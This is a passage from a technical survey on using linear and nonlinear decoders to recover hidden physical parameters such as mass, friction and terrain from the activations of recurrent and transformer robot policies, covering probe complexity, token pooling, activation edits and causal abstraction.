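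The accuracy gap between two decoder families can also be misread. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" for language models as the accuracy of an MLP minus that of the model's own output layer applied directly to a hidden layer. It treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. However, the MLP may only be rotating the activations into the directions that the output layer uses, which a linear map could also do. A linear decoder trained on the same hidden layer would distinguish these cases.

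If a linear family is too weak, many nonlinear families could replace it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a family's results shouldn't depend on the coordinates a network happens to use. For example, one policy might store u and v in two units, while another stores u + v and u − v. An unpenalized linear decoder scores the same on both. So does a decoder that can use all squares and pairwise products, because uv is a weighted sum of the squares of u + v and u − v. A decoder that can use only the product of the two units would recover the wiring perfectly from the first policy but not from the second, where that product is u² − v², which is always 0 here.

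The family also affects comparisons between policies. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two representations can appear different under a restricted family and identical under a more expressive one. They measure how much usable information each representation adds to the other, which is the quantity that conditional probing estimates. Suppose one policy stores u and v in memory and another stores only θ. With an MLP decoder, neither memory adds information about θ to the other. With a linear decoder, the memory of θ adds 1 bit to the memory of u and v, but the memory of u and v adds nothing to the memory of θ. A claim that one training method produces more information about θ than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family.

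### Accuracy against complexity

A researcher can vary the decoder's complexity and report the whole range of results instead of choosing one decoder family. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Pareto Probing* because they think that pursuing accuracy or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. Searching only for accuracy ends up measuring what is in the input sentence. Preferring only simplicity favors vectors that just identify the word, since a very simple decoder can hardly use anything else.

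"Pareto Probing" calls a decoder Pareto optimal if no other decoder is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal decoders form a frontier for each representation, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the frontier in one number. For linear decoders, the paper measures complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, a measure of its overall size. For MLPs, it measures complexity by the decoder's accuracy on the training data after retraining with shuffled labels. This measure also works for environment parameters, because a decoder can memorize random labels in its training data.

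Two hypothetical memories illustrate what the frontier adds. Memory A holds a slightly noisy estimate of mass, and memory B holds more complete evidence that still needs processing.

| Decoder | Complexity (0 to 1) | R² from A | R² from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Small MLP | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Large MLP | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A is better for simple decoders and B for complex ones. A has the higher hypervolume, 0.86 compared with 0.81, even though B allows more accurate prediction once the decoder is complex enough. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves for this reason. Like selectivity and description length, the frontier doesn't show whether the policy or the decoder did the inference.

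In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the decoding target. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT did worse than fastText and word-identity vectors at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. This task is too easy to show what BERT adds, since looking up each word's usual tag is already 86% accurate in English. When the decoder had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, though not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). A parameter visible in the current observation is likely to cause the same problem as part-of-speech tagging, so a plot for a policy's memory should include a frontier for the observation alone.

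## Decoding from transformer policies

A decoder can take a recurrent policy's whole memory state as input, but a transformer has a separate activation vector for every token at every layer. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao et al., 2023) trained a policy with 4 layers, 16 tokens and 192 activations per token at each layer, about 12,000 activations in total. A researcher has to choose which of these to give the decoder, and some choices let even a linear decoder do part of the inference itself.

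### Choosing and combining tokens

The simplest input for the decoder is the newest token at one layer, because the policy computes its next action from that token. Older tokens may hold information about θ that the newest one lacks, so some researchers use several. Concatenating all 16 tokens of the humanoid policy would give a linear decoder 3,072 weights at each layer, which is a lot for 700 training environments. Averaging the tokens keeps this at 192, but averaging can itself be a form of inference.

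As before, θ has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and each observation is θ plus noise of variance 4. The table gives the R² of three linear decoders for two hypothetical transformers after 16 observations.

| Contents of each token | Newest token | Average over tokens | Learned position weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own observation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of all observations so far | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

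The first transformer does not estimate the environment parameter, and the decoder computes the estimate itself by averaging the transformer's tokens. Averaging lowers the score for the second transformer because its early tokens hold poor estimates.

The decoder in the last column learns a number $s_t$ for each position and predicts

$$\hat\theta = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

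The decoder scores 0.80 in both cases, but it weights all 16 tokens equally in the first and puts all the weight on the newest token in the second. Studies that use this type of decoder should therefore report the weights along with the score.

These position weights are the same in every episode, so the prediction is still a weighted sum of activations. In ordinary attention, the weights depend on the activations, which makes the decoder nonlinear even if its last step is linear. For the vehicle whose motor may be wired backward, θ is the product of the command u and the movement v, each +1 or −1. Suppose one token holds u and v, and a second holds only zeros. One attention head can put nearly all its weight on the first token when u is 1 and on the second when u is −1, so it outputs v or 0. Another head does the reverse. Subtracting its output from the first head's gives uv, so this decoder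 recovers the wiring perfectly, which a linear decoder given u and v cannot do.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes decoders that estimate a language model's expected reward from activations averaged over ten tokens. Ridge regression reached a correlation of 0.834 with the true values, and seven MLPs reached between 0.754 and 0.814. A linear decoder was evidently enough after averaging, but the comparison doesn't show what the averaging contributed, because every decoder received the same averages.

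### Layers and context length

Before the first layer, the newest token contains only the policy's current input, so it can't contain θ unless that input reveals it. Otherwise, attention has to bring in evidence from older tokens. If each token records a push u and the noisy acceleration a that followed, a transformer could estimate 1/m as follows.

1. In layer 1, the transformer's own MLP computes ua and u² at every token.
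2. In layer 2, attention averages both products over all tokens and adds the averages to the newest one.
3. The MLP in layer 2 divides the first average by the second.

A linear decoder would find 1/m at the newest token after layer 2 but probably not after layer 1. If the acceleration a arrives only with the next observation, the transformer needs an extra layer to get u and a into the same token. In later layers, the decoder's score may fall because the network has converted the estimate into an action.

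The layer where a parameter seems to emerge depends on the decoder, and an MLP may find it in an earlier layer than a linear decoder does. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) studies transformers in which each token covers a stretch of a time series. MLP decoders predicted properties such as volatility about as well from the embedding layer, before any attention, as from later layers, whereas linear decoders improved after the embedding. The paper explains that an MLP can recover the raw values and apply the property's formula itself.

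An MLP decoder's score at the newest token can also rise between layers even if the policy has not inferred the parameter. Attention may have copied u and a from an older token, which lets the decoder do the division.

Some policies may never compute θ. In the puck example, a tap of speed v made the puck slide a distance d. To send it a distance D, the arm needs the speed

$$v\sqrt{D/d}$$

and the friction coefficient has canceled out. The policy can look up the tap whenever it has to strike and calculate the speed directly. If D is always the same, the chosen speed still reveals the friction. If D changes from strike to strike, a decoder has to combine the speed with D to work out the friction, and between strikes the newest token may contain nothing about it.

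These possibilities predict different patterns:

| What the policy does | Newest token | Older tokens | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates θ at the newest token | Linear score jumps in a middle layer and may fall near the output | Each may hold the estimate from its own time step | Score rises as evidence accumulates |
| Stores intermediate results in older tokens | Score stays low until the layer that reads them | Linear score rises over the layers | Score rises at the older tokens |
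| Looks up past transitions for each decision | Score is high only when the decision depends on θ, if at all | Raw evidence, which an MLP may be able to use | Score levels off once the context contains a useful transition |

A fixed context window limits all three. The humanoid policy runs at 50 steps per second, so its 16 tokens cover only 0.32 seconds. At each step, it has to infer the effects of a payload or a slippery floor from that window alone. A decoder's score should stop rising after 0.32 seconds, whereas an LSTM's memory could keep improving.

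### Hidden weights in in-context regression

The best-known comparison of decoders on this kind of problem comes from supervised learning. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on sequences of 40 pairs x and y, where y = w · x. Each sequence has its own hidden weight vector w, and the transformer predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Here w corresponds to θ; for example, if x is a force and y the resulting acceleration, w is 1/m.

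The transformer's predictions closely matched those of least-squares regression, with a squared difference below 0.01. When the data contained noise, they best matched those of ridge regression with the penalty that gives the posterior mean. The transformer therefore behaved as if it had inferred w, and Akyürek and colleagues used decoders to look for w inside it.

They chose two targets for four-dimensional problems, the moment vector (the sum of $x_i y_i$ over the examples so far) and the least-squares estimate of w. These are the vector versions of the evidence statistic A and the estimate A/B in the block example. They trained a separate decoder for every layer and every number of examples. Each decoder had learned position weights, followed by either a linear layer or an MLP with 512 hidden units.

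The MLP was more accurate for both targets. It could predict the moment vector from around layer 7 and w from around layer 12, as expected if the transformer first computed the moment vector and then used it to solve for w. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the transformer encodes both quantities nonlinearly. The MLP may instead have done part of the calculation itself, but it apparently couldn't compute w from the activations at layer 7, so the layers in between must have done some of it.

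The two targets, w and the moment vector, are hard to distinguish when there are many examples. With the standard Gaussian inputs and weights of this experiment, a linear prediction of w from the moment vector after n examples has an expected R² of n/(n + 5), which is 0.44 after four examples and 0.89 after 40. A decoder could therefore score well on w late in the sequence even if the transformer had computed only the moment vector, so the results for small n are more informative.

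Akyürek and colleagues also note that decoding failed at the input layer, and they take this as a sign that success in later layers isn't trivial. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each x and y is a separate token, and the decoder combines all tokens into one weighted sum before applying its MLP. With several examples, it therefore can't multiply each x by its own y, however large the MLP is. A decoder that multiplied neighboring tokens before pooling the results could compute the moment vector from the raw input.

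A second transformer, the control, was trained with every entry of w set to 1, so it could predict y by adding up the entries of x. On sequences with random weights, decoders recovered the moment vector significantly less well from the control than from the main model. The control resembles a policy trained in one fixed environment. Training with varied weights therefore changed what a decoder could recover, but the control's task also didn't require it to retain earlier examples in a usable form, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the calculation the main model did itself.

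One-layer transformers behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like least squares. Transformer policies for robots often have only three or four layers, so they may adapt without forming an accurate estimate of the environment parameters at any layer.

### Planning results stored in older tokens

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, decoded from older tokens as well as the newest one. Their three-layer transformers learned to navigate 5×5 grids and branching mazes. Each environment has a new reward location and a new random code for every position. The transformer receives a record of earlier exploration, with one transition per token, followed by a query token for the agent's current position, and has to output the best action. The older tokens can't attend to the query, so the information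 in them doesn't depend on the agent's current position.

In the grids, ridge decoders recovered the agent's coordinates from the query token at layer 2, with a total error below one square. They also recovered the direction to the goal accurately, using its sine and cosine as targets. By layer 2, both quantities could be decoded from the older tokens too. With one transition in context, the query activations for different positions showed no spatial order, but with 250, their arrangement resembled the grid.

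Fang and Rajan tested these decoders on 60 environments held out from a set of 600. But all 600 came from the transformer's training set, which had only 21 goal locations, so the decoders' training and test environments shared goals. The result shows that the decoders work with new position codes, but it doesn't show whether they work with new goals.

They also decoded each position's value, which shrinks by a constant factor with every step from the goal. The error was only 0.04 in the last layer when that factor was 0.8. But the decoder did better when they replaced the number of steps with the straight-line distance, although the agent can't move diagonally. They concluded that the transformer represents the layout of the grid rather than the value. A decoder for friction could similarly succeed because the policy tracks something correlated with friction, such as how often the robot slips.

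In the mazes, the best action is to go back toward the root everywhere except at six positions on the path from the root to the goal. Linear decoders could detect from an earlier token whether its transition lay on that path. Their accuracy improved over the layers, first for transitions close to the goal or far from it and then for those in between, as if the transformer had pieced the path together.

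Masking experiments suggest that the transformer uses these markings. In the last layer, Fang and Rajan let the query token attend only to transitions that involved the current position, and the output didn't change. The output got worse when they let the token attend only to transitions that were not on the path. So the transformer seems to mark the path in advance and look up the mark when it selects an action. A researcher who decoded only from the query token before the last layer might miss these markings.

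Fang and Rajan used only linear decoders, and their main text covers only variables that decoded well, so it is unclear what an MLP would have added or which variables the linear decoders missed. The hidden properties in their study are goals and layouts, so it doesn't test whether a transformer infers physical parameters.

### Terrain clusters in humanoid policies

Radosavovic and colleagues trained their humanoid policy with randomized physics but didn't fit a decoder. They had the robot walk over flat ground, down a slope and over flat ground again, and recorded the last layer's 192 activations at every step. They reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points together. When they colored the points by terrain, they saw clear clusters. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion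 over Challenging Terrain* (2024), Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues found six clusters for six terrains in a successor policy.

Neither the training nor the projection used the terrain labels, so the clusters show that the activations differ between these stretches of walking. They are weaker evidence of stored terrain information than a decoder's score in held-out environments would be. Activations from consecutive steps are similar, so t-SNE can group the steps of one stretch whatever the terrain is. Training a decoder on some walks and testing it on others would address this problem. The clusters may also reflect the gait rather than anything the policy remembers about the ground, because the robot took smaller steps on the slope and the last layer leads directly to the action. A comparison with the current observation would help here.

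A two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out small signals that a linear decoder can still recover, so a lack of clusters in the plot wouldn't show that the information is missing.

The successor policy's behavior on sand suggests a better test. The robot's hip joint followed the same path on sand as on a hard trail, but the policy applied more torque on sand. A decoder given only the hip position couldn't distinguish the two surfaces. But each token also contains a previous action, which may already reflect the higher torque, so the comparison with the current input has to include that action.

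### Physical parameters in transformer policies

No published study seems to have fitted both linear and nonlinear decoders for a hidden physical parameter to a transformer policy trained with domain randomization. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) fits both types to robot policies that take images and instructions, varies the width of the MLP, and repeats the comparison with shuffled labels. However, it decodes the fraction of the episode that remains, which changes at every step, rather than a physical parameter.

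*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) predicts physical properties of robots, but with networks trained for that purpose. The root-mean-square error was 0.0239 for a transformer, 0.0202 for an LSTM and 0.0253 for an MLP. The system's walking policy receives a description of the robot's body as input, so it doesn't have to infer one. These networks can still serve as the full-history benchmark for a decoder of the policy's activations.

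The way a policy is trained may also affect whether it forms an estimate of the environment parameters. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupedal Locomotion via Terrain Transformer*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first trained a teacher policy that receives the terrain, contact forces and physical parameters and compresses them into 12 numbers. A common next step is to train a second policy, the student, to estimate those numbers from past observations. Lai and colleagues instead trained a transformer student to copy the teacher's actions given the last 20 steps, without requiring it to estimate the numbers. It earned an average return of 20.43 in simulation, compared with 20.20 for a student that estimates the 12 numbers and 20.89 for the teacher. The two students also had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the estimate.

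The teacher's 12 numbers would be a useful decoding target for such a transformer, alongside the raw masses and frictions, because they summarize the environment and a successful policy already uses them. A researcher could fit a linear decoder and an MLP at every layer, on the newest token and on older ones separately, and repeat this for several context lengths. If the linear decoder's score at the newest token jumped in a middle layer, while an MLP could already predict the numbers from the pooled tokens of earlier layers, the policy would probably have combined evidence spread across tokens into something close to the teacher's summary.

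## Whether linear decodability shows that later layers can read a parameter

Linear decodability is a good reason to think that later layers can read a parameter, because each later unit starts by taking a weighted sum, as a linear decoder does. For example, researchers often draw this conclusion when a linear decoder recovers friction from a policy's activations. But later layers may not use the decoded parameter, and they may use others that a linear decoder can't recover.

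### The argument from weighted sums

A unit in the layer after h computes φ(w · h + b). If θ equals w · h + b for some w and b, a single unit with those values computes θ before applying φ. If h encodes only a push and the resulting acceleration, several units have to compute their ratio first, which takes at least one more layer.

This way of thinking comes from neuroscience, where a common simple model of a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. A linear decoder then does what one downstream neuron could do. This restriction is useful because a strong enough decoder could identify faces from activity in the retina, which contains nearly all the information needed, even though later brain areas do the recognizing. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies this discussion to machine learning and relates the choice of decoder to the goal of the research.

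Neuroscientists usually don't know which neurons receive the activity they record, or with what weights. A researcher studying a policy network has all the weights and can check what the later layers do with h.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that linear decoding succeeds in transformers because of their architecture. Each layer adds its output to a running activation vector, attention passes on a linear function of each token's activations, and the output layer takes weighted sums. The paper's main theorem states that a feature that passes through such linear interfaces must lie in the same directions in every context.

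The theorem's definitions already contain much of its conclusion. A feature counts as "communicable" only if a weighted sum of the network's outputs recovers it, or some function of it, in every context. Linear decodability is therefore an assumption, and the theorem doesn't show that everything a network uses is communicable in this sense. For example, attention can carry two numbers to the newest token through a linear map, and the MLP at that token can multiply them. The product then affects the output, although no linear decoder could recover it before the multiplication.

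Two influential explanations of linear structure in language models have a similar limit. Lee and colleagues point out that they apply only to the last layer, just before the linear output. In a policy, the linear output has to produce the action, and this does not require θ itself to be linearly decodable.

### A parameter that the policy ignores

Suppose a policy's last hidden layer is h = (x, θ), where x depends only on the current observation, and the output weights are (1, 0), so the action is x. A linear decoder with weights (0, 1) recovers θ perfectly, but changing θ in this layer never changes the action. The output layer could read θ if its second weight were nonzero, but training has set that weight to zero.

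In a recurrent policy, the same activations also feed the gates at the next time step. A parameter that the output layer does not use at one step may still influence a later action through the gates, so a researcher has to check both.

Allchin gives an example of decodability without good control in Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that served as the policy in some of his experiments. The model and its environment added binary digits to a sequence, with the order of turns chosen at random, and the model earned a reward if the final number was divisible by 7. The hidden state was the remainder when the number so far was divided by 7. Before any reinforcement learning, a linear decoder identified this remainder with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14 to 0.20. Yet the model earned 0.21 of the best possible reward, barely more than the 0.18 for random play.

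Reward and the linear decoder's accuracy didn't move together during training. In one run, reward collapsed to 0.06 while the decoder's accuracy was 0.78. In another, two checkpoints 15 training iterations apart earned 0.96 and 0.86 of the best reward, but their decoder accuracies were 1.00 and 0.46. A high linear score therefore isn't a reliable sign that the later layers use the remainder well. Low reward doesn't prove that the model ignored the remainder, since the model may have used it badly.

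### A parameter that only a nonlinear layer can read

Linear decodability isn't necessary either. In the example of the motor that may be wired backward, no linear decoder can recover the wiring θ = uv from a memory that holds only the command u and the movement v. A policy head with two ReLU units can, because

$$uv = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u-v) - 1$$

If u and v are equal, one unit outputs 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both units output 0 and the result is −1.

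Saurez and colleagues observed this in a two-layer transformer they trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear decoder on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the network arranged its number representations in a circle. The linear decoder also succeeded in exactly those runs, so the MLP head allowed a linearly decodable arrangement but didn't require one.

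This gap couldn't have appeared with a linear output layer, because a linear decoder could copy the output weights. Many policies, including the puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues, have an MLP between the decoded activations and the action. A low linear score on the memory of such a policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy can't read θ.

Recurrent networks can also store variables in forms that a single direction doesn't capture. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, that arrange token positions in concentric layers.

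### Matching the decoder to the layers that remain

A decoder meant to test what later layers could read should be able to compute what those layers can compute. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) states the general rule that the decoder's architecture should mirror the component that would use the information. The rule gives a linear decoder for a linear output layer with a softmax. When the component is very expressive, the rule comes close to the advice of Pimentel and colleagues to extract as much information as possible.

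| What follows the decoded activations | What it can compute | Matching decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear output layer | Weighted sums | Linear decoder |
| MLP head | Nonlinear functions, including approximate products and ratios | MLP with the same number and width of hidden layers |
| Recurrent gates | Products of gates with new or stored values | One recurrent step that also receives the next input, then a copy of the output layers |
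| Transformer block | Averages over tokens with weights that depend on the activations, then an MLP | Attention over the same tokens, then an MLP of the same size |

The recurrent row is easy to underestimate. Suppose an LSTM's hidden state holds the command u, and the movement v arrives as the next input. One cell can have an input gate that is near 1 when u = 1 and near 0 when u = −1, with tanh(v) as its candidate update. A second cell can have the opposite gate and the candidate tanh(−v). If both cells start at zero, their contents add up to

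$$\tanh(uv) \approx 0.76\,uv$$

A single step recovered the wiring, even though the stored command contained no information about it. The matching decoder therefore also has to receive the next input. Its score then measures what the memory and the new input reveal together, so the researcher should compare it with the score of a decoder that receives only the new input.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* argues from the linearity of the output layer that results shouldn't depend on a network's coordinates. Multiplying the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse changes the coordinates but leaves every output unchanged. This condition doesn't favor a linear decoder over an MLP, because a linear decoder and the first layer of an ordinary MLP can both absorb the matrix.

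Matching the decoder's architecture to that of the policy's head also has limits. The decoder can use all its units to recover θ, whereas the head has to compute every motor command with the same number of units. The decoder may also need very large weights to pick up a faint signal, and the trained head might not have such weights. A good score therefore means only that a component with this architecture could recover θ. A bad score is more informative if the decoder had enough data and trained well, because it suggests that no choice of weights would let the component recover θ. Even then, the action may depend on something correlated with θ.

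The rule also becomes less informative further from the output. At an early layer of a deep transformer, the matching decoder is nearly a whole transformer. If it succeeds, the remaining layers could still infer θ, but the policy may not have started to. A linear decoder is weaker than those layers, but it better shows how much of the inference the policy has already done.

### Terrain heights in a blind walking policy

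Pan and colleagues decoded successive layers of a humanoid robot's policy, up to the action. The robot has no cameras, so it learns about stairs only through contact. Its policy has an LSTM with 256 units, followed by a shared 256-unit layer that the paper calls the trunk, two more hidden layers with 256 and 128 units, and the output.

During training, an auxiliary network had to reconstruct several quantities from the trunk: the robot's velocity, a noise-free version of its next observation, and the height of the ground at 54 nearby points. The total loss was

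$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$$

where the first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the second is the reconstruction error. The second term changes the LSTM and the trunk directly but not the two layers after them. The deployed policy doesn't use the auxiliary network.

Pan and colleagues froze the policy and fitted ridge decoders to the trunk and both later layers, with separate environments for training and testing. For each quantity, one decoder predicted the true value from the simulator and another predicted the value that the auxiliary network had reconstructed. These are the R² scores at the last hidden layer:

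| Quantity | True value | Reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|
| Ground heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Linear velocity of the robot's base | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Angular velocity of the base | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Whole observation | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Only a linear output follows this layer, so a linear decoder matches the architecture. At the trunk, the matching decoder would be an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units.

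The gap between 0.54 and 0.92 probably comes mostly from what a blind robot can't know. Let y be a true height and r its reconstruction. If r is the best possible guess of y from the trunk, which training on squared error aims for, the remaining error y − r is uncorrelated with all later activations. A linear decoder at a later layer then explains the same amount of variance in y as in r, so

$$R^2(y) = R^2(r)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

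The published scores give a variance ratio of 0.54/0.92, or 0.59. On this reading, the trunk determines about 59% of the variance in ground height, and a linear decoder can still recover 92% of that part just before the output. These figures are approximate, because the reconstruction is imperfect and its training target was the ground one control step later. The reconstructed height plays the same role as the posterior mean did for noisy observations.

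The robot's first collision with a stair fits this explanation. At contact, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The reconstructed slope rose above 0.5 after 0.42 seconds and moved back toward the true value after about a second, once the robot had a foot on the first step.

### What the terrain scores leave open

The reconstruction loss trains the trunk to make terrain recoverable, so the result doesn't show what a policy trained only on reward would store. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained an LSTM to predict the next observation in the game Flappy Bird, with and without a similar loss, which required a linear decoder to recover the bird's height, speed and rotation. The added loss made those three variables easier to decode, as well as others it didn't include. Those other variables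 were more decodable than in an untrained network only when the loss was added.

Pan and colleagues emphasize that terrain remains decodable after two layers that the reconstruction loss doesn't train directly. But a layer with 256 units can pass on a strong signal even if the policy doesn't need it. One could measure how much of the signal passes through an untrained head by putting one on the same trunk and refitting the decoders.

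The last hidden layer can also hold a lot of information that the output layer doesn't use. The 50 numbers in the observation include three for each joint and 11 others, which implies 13 joints. The output layer therefore takes 13 weighted sums of 128 activations, which leaves at least 115 independent directions in which the activations can change without affecting the action, and the ridge decoder can use all of them.

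Terrain may be decodable near the output because the action depends on it. If the policy lifts the robot's feet higher on steeper stairs, the slope can be inferred from the joint commands. Suppose the last layer held only the command θ + x, where x is unrelated to θ and has the same variance. A linear decoder would recover θ with an R² of 0.5 because the action depends on θ, even though the layer holds no separate estimate of θ for the output layer to read.

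Decoding the terrain from the 13 joint commands alone, before exploration noise is added, would test whether the output layer can use the terrain information. These commands contain everything that the output layer reads from the last hidden layer. If this decoder does as well as the one that uses all 128 activations, the terrain information lies in directions that affect the action. A much worse result would mean that most of the information lies where the output layer can't use it.

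Even if a decoder predicts the terrain well from the commands, it could be using information that was already in the current observation. The robot's tilt and joint angles partly reveal the ground under it, and the whole observation can be decoded with an R² of 0.97. The researcher would therefore need a baseline that predicts the terrain from the observation alone. It would also help to decode the friction and link masses, which the simulator randomized as well. They are closer to environment parameters than the terrain, which changes as the robot walks.

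Pan and colleagues make a similar distinction about their theoretical result, noting that it concerns the best achievable return rather than the policy that training produces. If the trunk determines the hidden quantities exactly and the policy class is expressive enough, the best policy given the observation and the trunk does at least as well as the best policy given the observation and those quantities. This is because a policy can compute the quantities from the trunk and then act on them.

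### Edits along the decoded direction

A linear decoder also supplies a direction to edit. To change its prediction from $\hat\theta$ to θ′ with the smallest possible change to the activations, a researcher replaces h with

$$h' = h + (\theta' - \hat\theta)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

and observes whether the action changes as it should for θ′.

Allchin used this kind of edit on GRU policies. In one task, the agent chose about half the digits in a binary sequence and earned a reward if the sequence ended in 101. The hidden state was easy to decode: the decoder's accuracy was 0.65 higher than that of always guessing the most common state. He edited the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the policy's preferred action changed to the one the automaton's rules predicted.

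Across five policies trained only on reward, the edits worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Two of these policies were no better than random, and three were clearly above it. In seven policies that had also learned to predict the state during training, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. The decoded direction affected the action in some policies and had no visible effect in others. The method would work the same way for friction.

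A failed edit doesn't prove that the policy ignores the variable. Suppose h = (θ, θ), the output weights are (1, 0), and an unpenalized decoder uses the weights (0, 1). The action depends entirely on θ, but the edit changes only the second copy, so it has no effect. A lightly penalized ridge decoder would put a weight of about ½ on each copy, so its edit would change both copies and therefore the action. Allchin doesn't claim that the state goes unused in the two policies where the edits failed.

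An edit can also succeed in changing the action when the later layers don't use the memory's estimate of θ. Suppose the action depends only on the current observation x, which is correlated with θ, and the memory also holds a noisy estimate of θ. A decoder that combines the two will give some weight to x, so its edit changes x and therefore the action. Random edits don't rule this out, because they rarely point along x.

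### Steering when the readout fails

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports cases where adding a vector to a language model's activations changes its output as intended, even though linear readouts can't decode the correct answer from those activations. To make the vector, Nadaf averaged the activations for prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. He then added the vector to the activations for new prompts.

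To test decodability, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. He counted a task as decodable if the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases, and as steerable if the added vector gave more than 10% accuracy. Of 72 combinations of task and model, 58 met both criteria, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 0.88 accuracy, but the logit lens scored at most 0.056 at any layer.

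This is weaker evidence against linear decoders than it may seem, because the logit lens is a fixed readout. It fails if the answer lies in a direction that the output layer doesn't use, such as θ when h = (x, θ) and the output weights are (1, 0). Nadaf also trained a correction for each layer, but it could only rescale and shift individual activations, not combine them. This correction made the answer decodable in 1 of 14 cases. The paper reports 14 steerable-only cases for this test but 10 in its main table. The main text reports no ordinary linear decoder with freely trained weights.

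An MLP decoder recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 steerable-only cases. The clearest case was naming a word's first letter in Gemma-2-9B, where the MLP scored 0.91 and the logit lens 0.08. Nadaf interprets these five as nonlinear encodings, but a linear decoder might have done just as well. The MLP also scored 0.82 to 0.88 at naming the colors of objects, but this doesn't show that it decoded them, because it scored 0.88 to 0.99 on shuffled labels. Ten guesses cover most of the common colors.

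The added vector and the readout also concern different things. The vector seems to encode an instruction, such as "name the capital", while the readout tests for the answer, such as "Paris". For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best with the vector added at layer 4 of 32, which left 28 layers to compute the answer. A fairer test would be to decode which task the model is doing. Likewise, adding a vector for "heavy" to a robot policy's memory could change the torque many layers later, even if no decoder can find the new torque in the memory. Failing to decode the torque wouldn't show that the memory lacks a readable record of the mass.

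### Nonlinear edits can prove too much

If θ is encoded nonlinearly, these edits can use a more flexible map in place of a straight direction, but the test is informative only if the map's complexity is limited. Causal abstraction is a general framework for such tests. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables onto the network's activations, changes a variable in both, and checks whether the outputs still agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

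A flexible map can compute a parameter that the memory doesn't store, as in the wiring example. Suppose the memory holds only u and v. A nonlinear map can convert them into u and θ = uv, flip θ, and convert the result back, which turns v into −v. The memory now records the motor moving the other way. If the policy uses that record, its next command changes just as it would if the memory had stored θ and someone had flipped it. The test would then support the claim that the memory stores the wiring, even though the map did the multiplication.

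Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity once maps need not be linear. They conclude that causal tests need an assumption about how networks encode information. For a policy, one could assume that a map no more complex than the layers after the memory can read the information, because those layers limit what the policy can extract. But the trade-off remains when many layers follow the memory, because a map as complex as those layers could do much of the inference.
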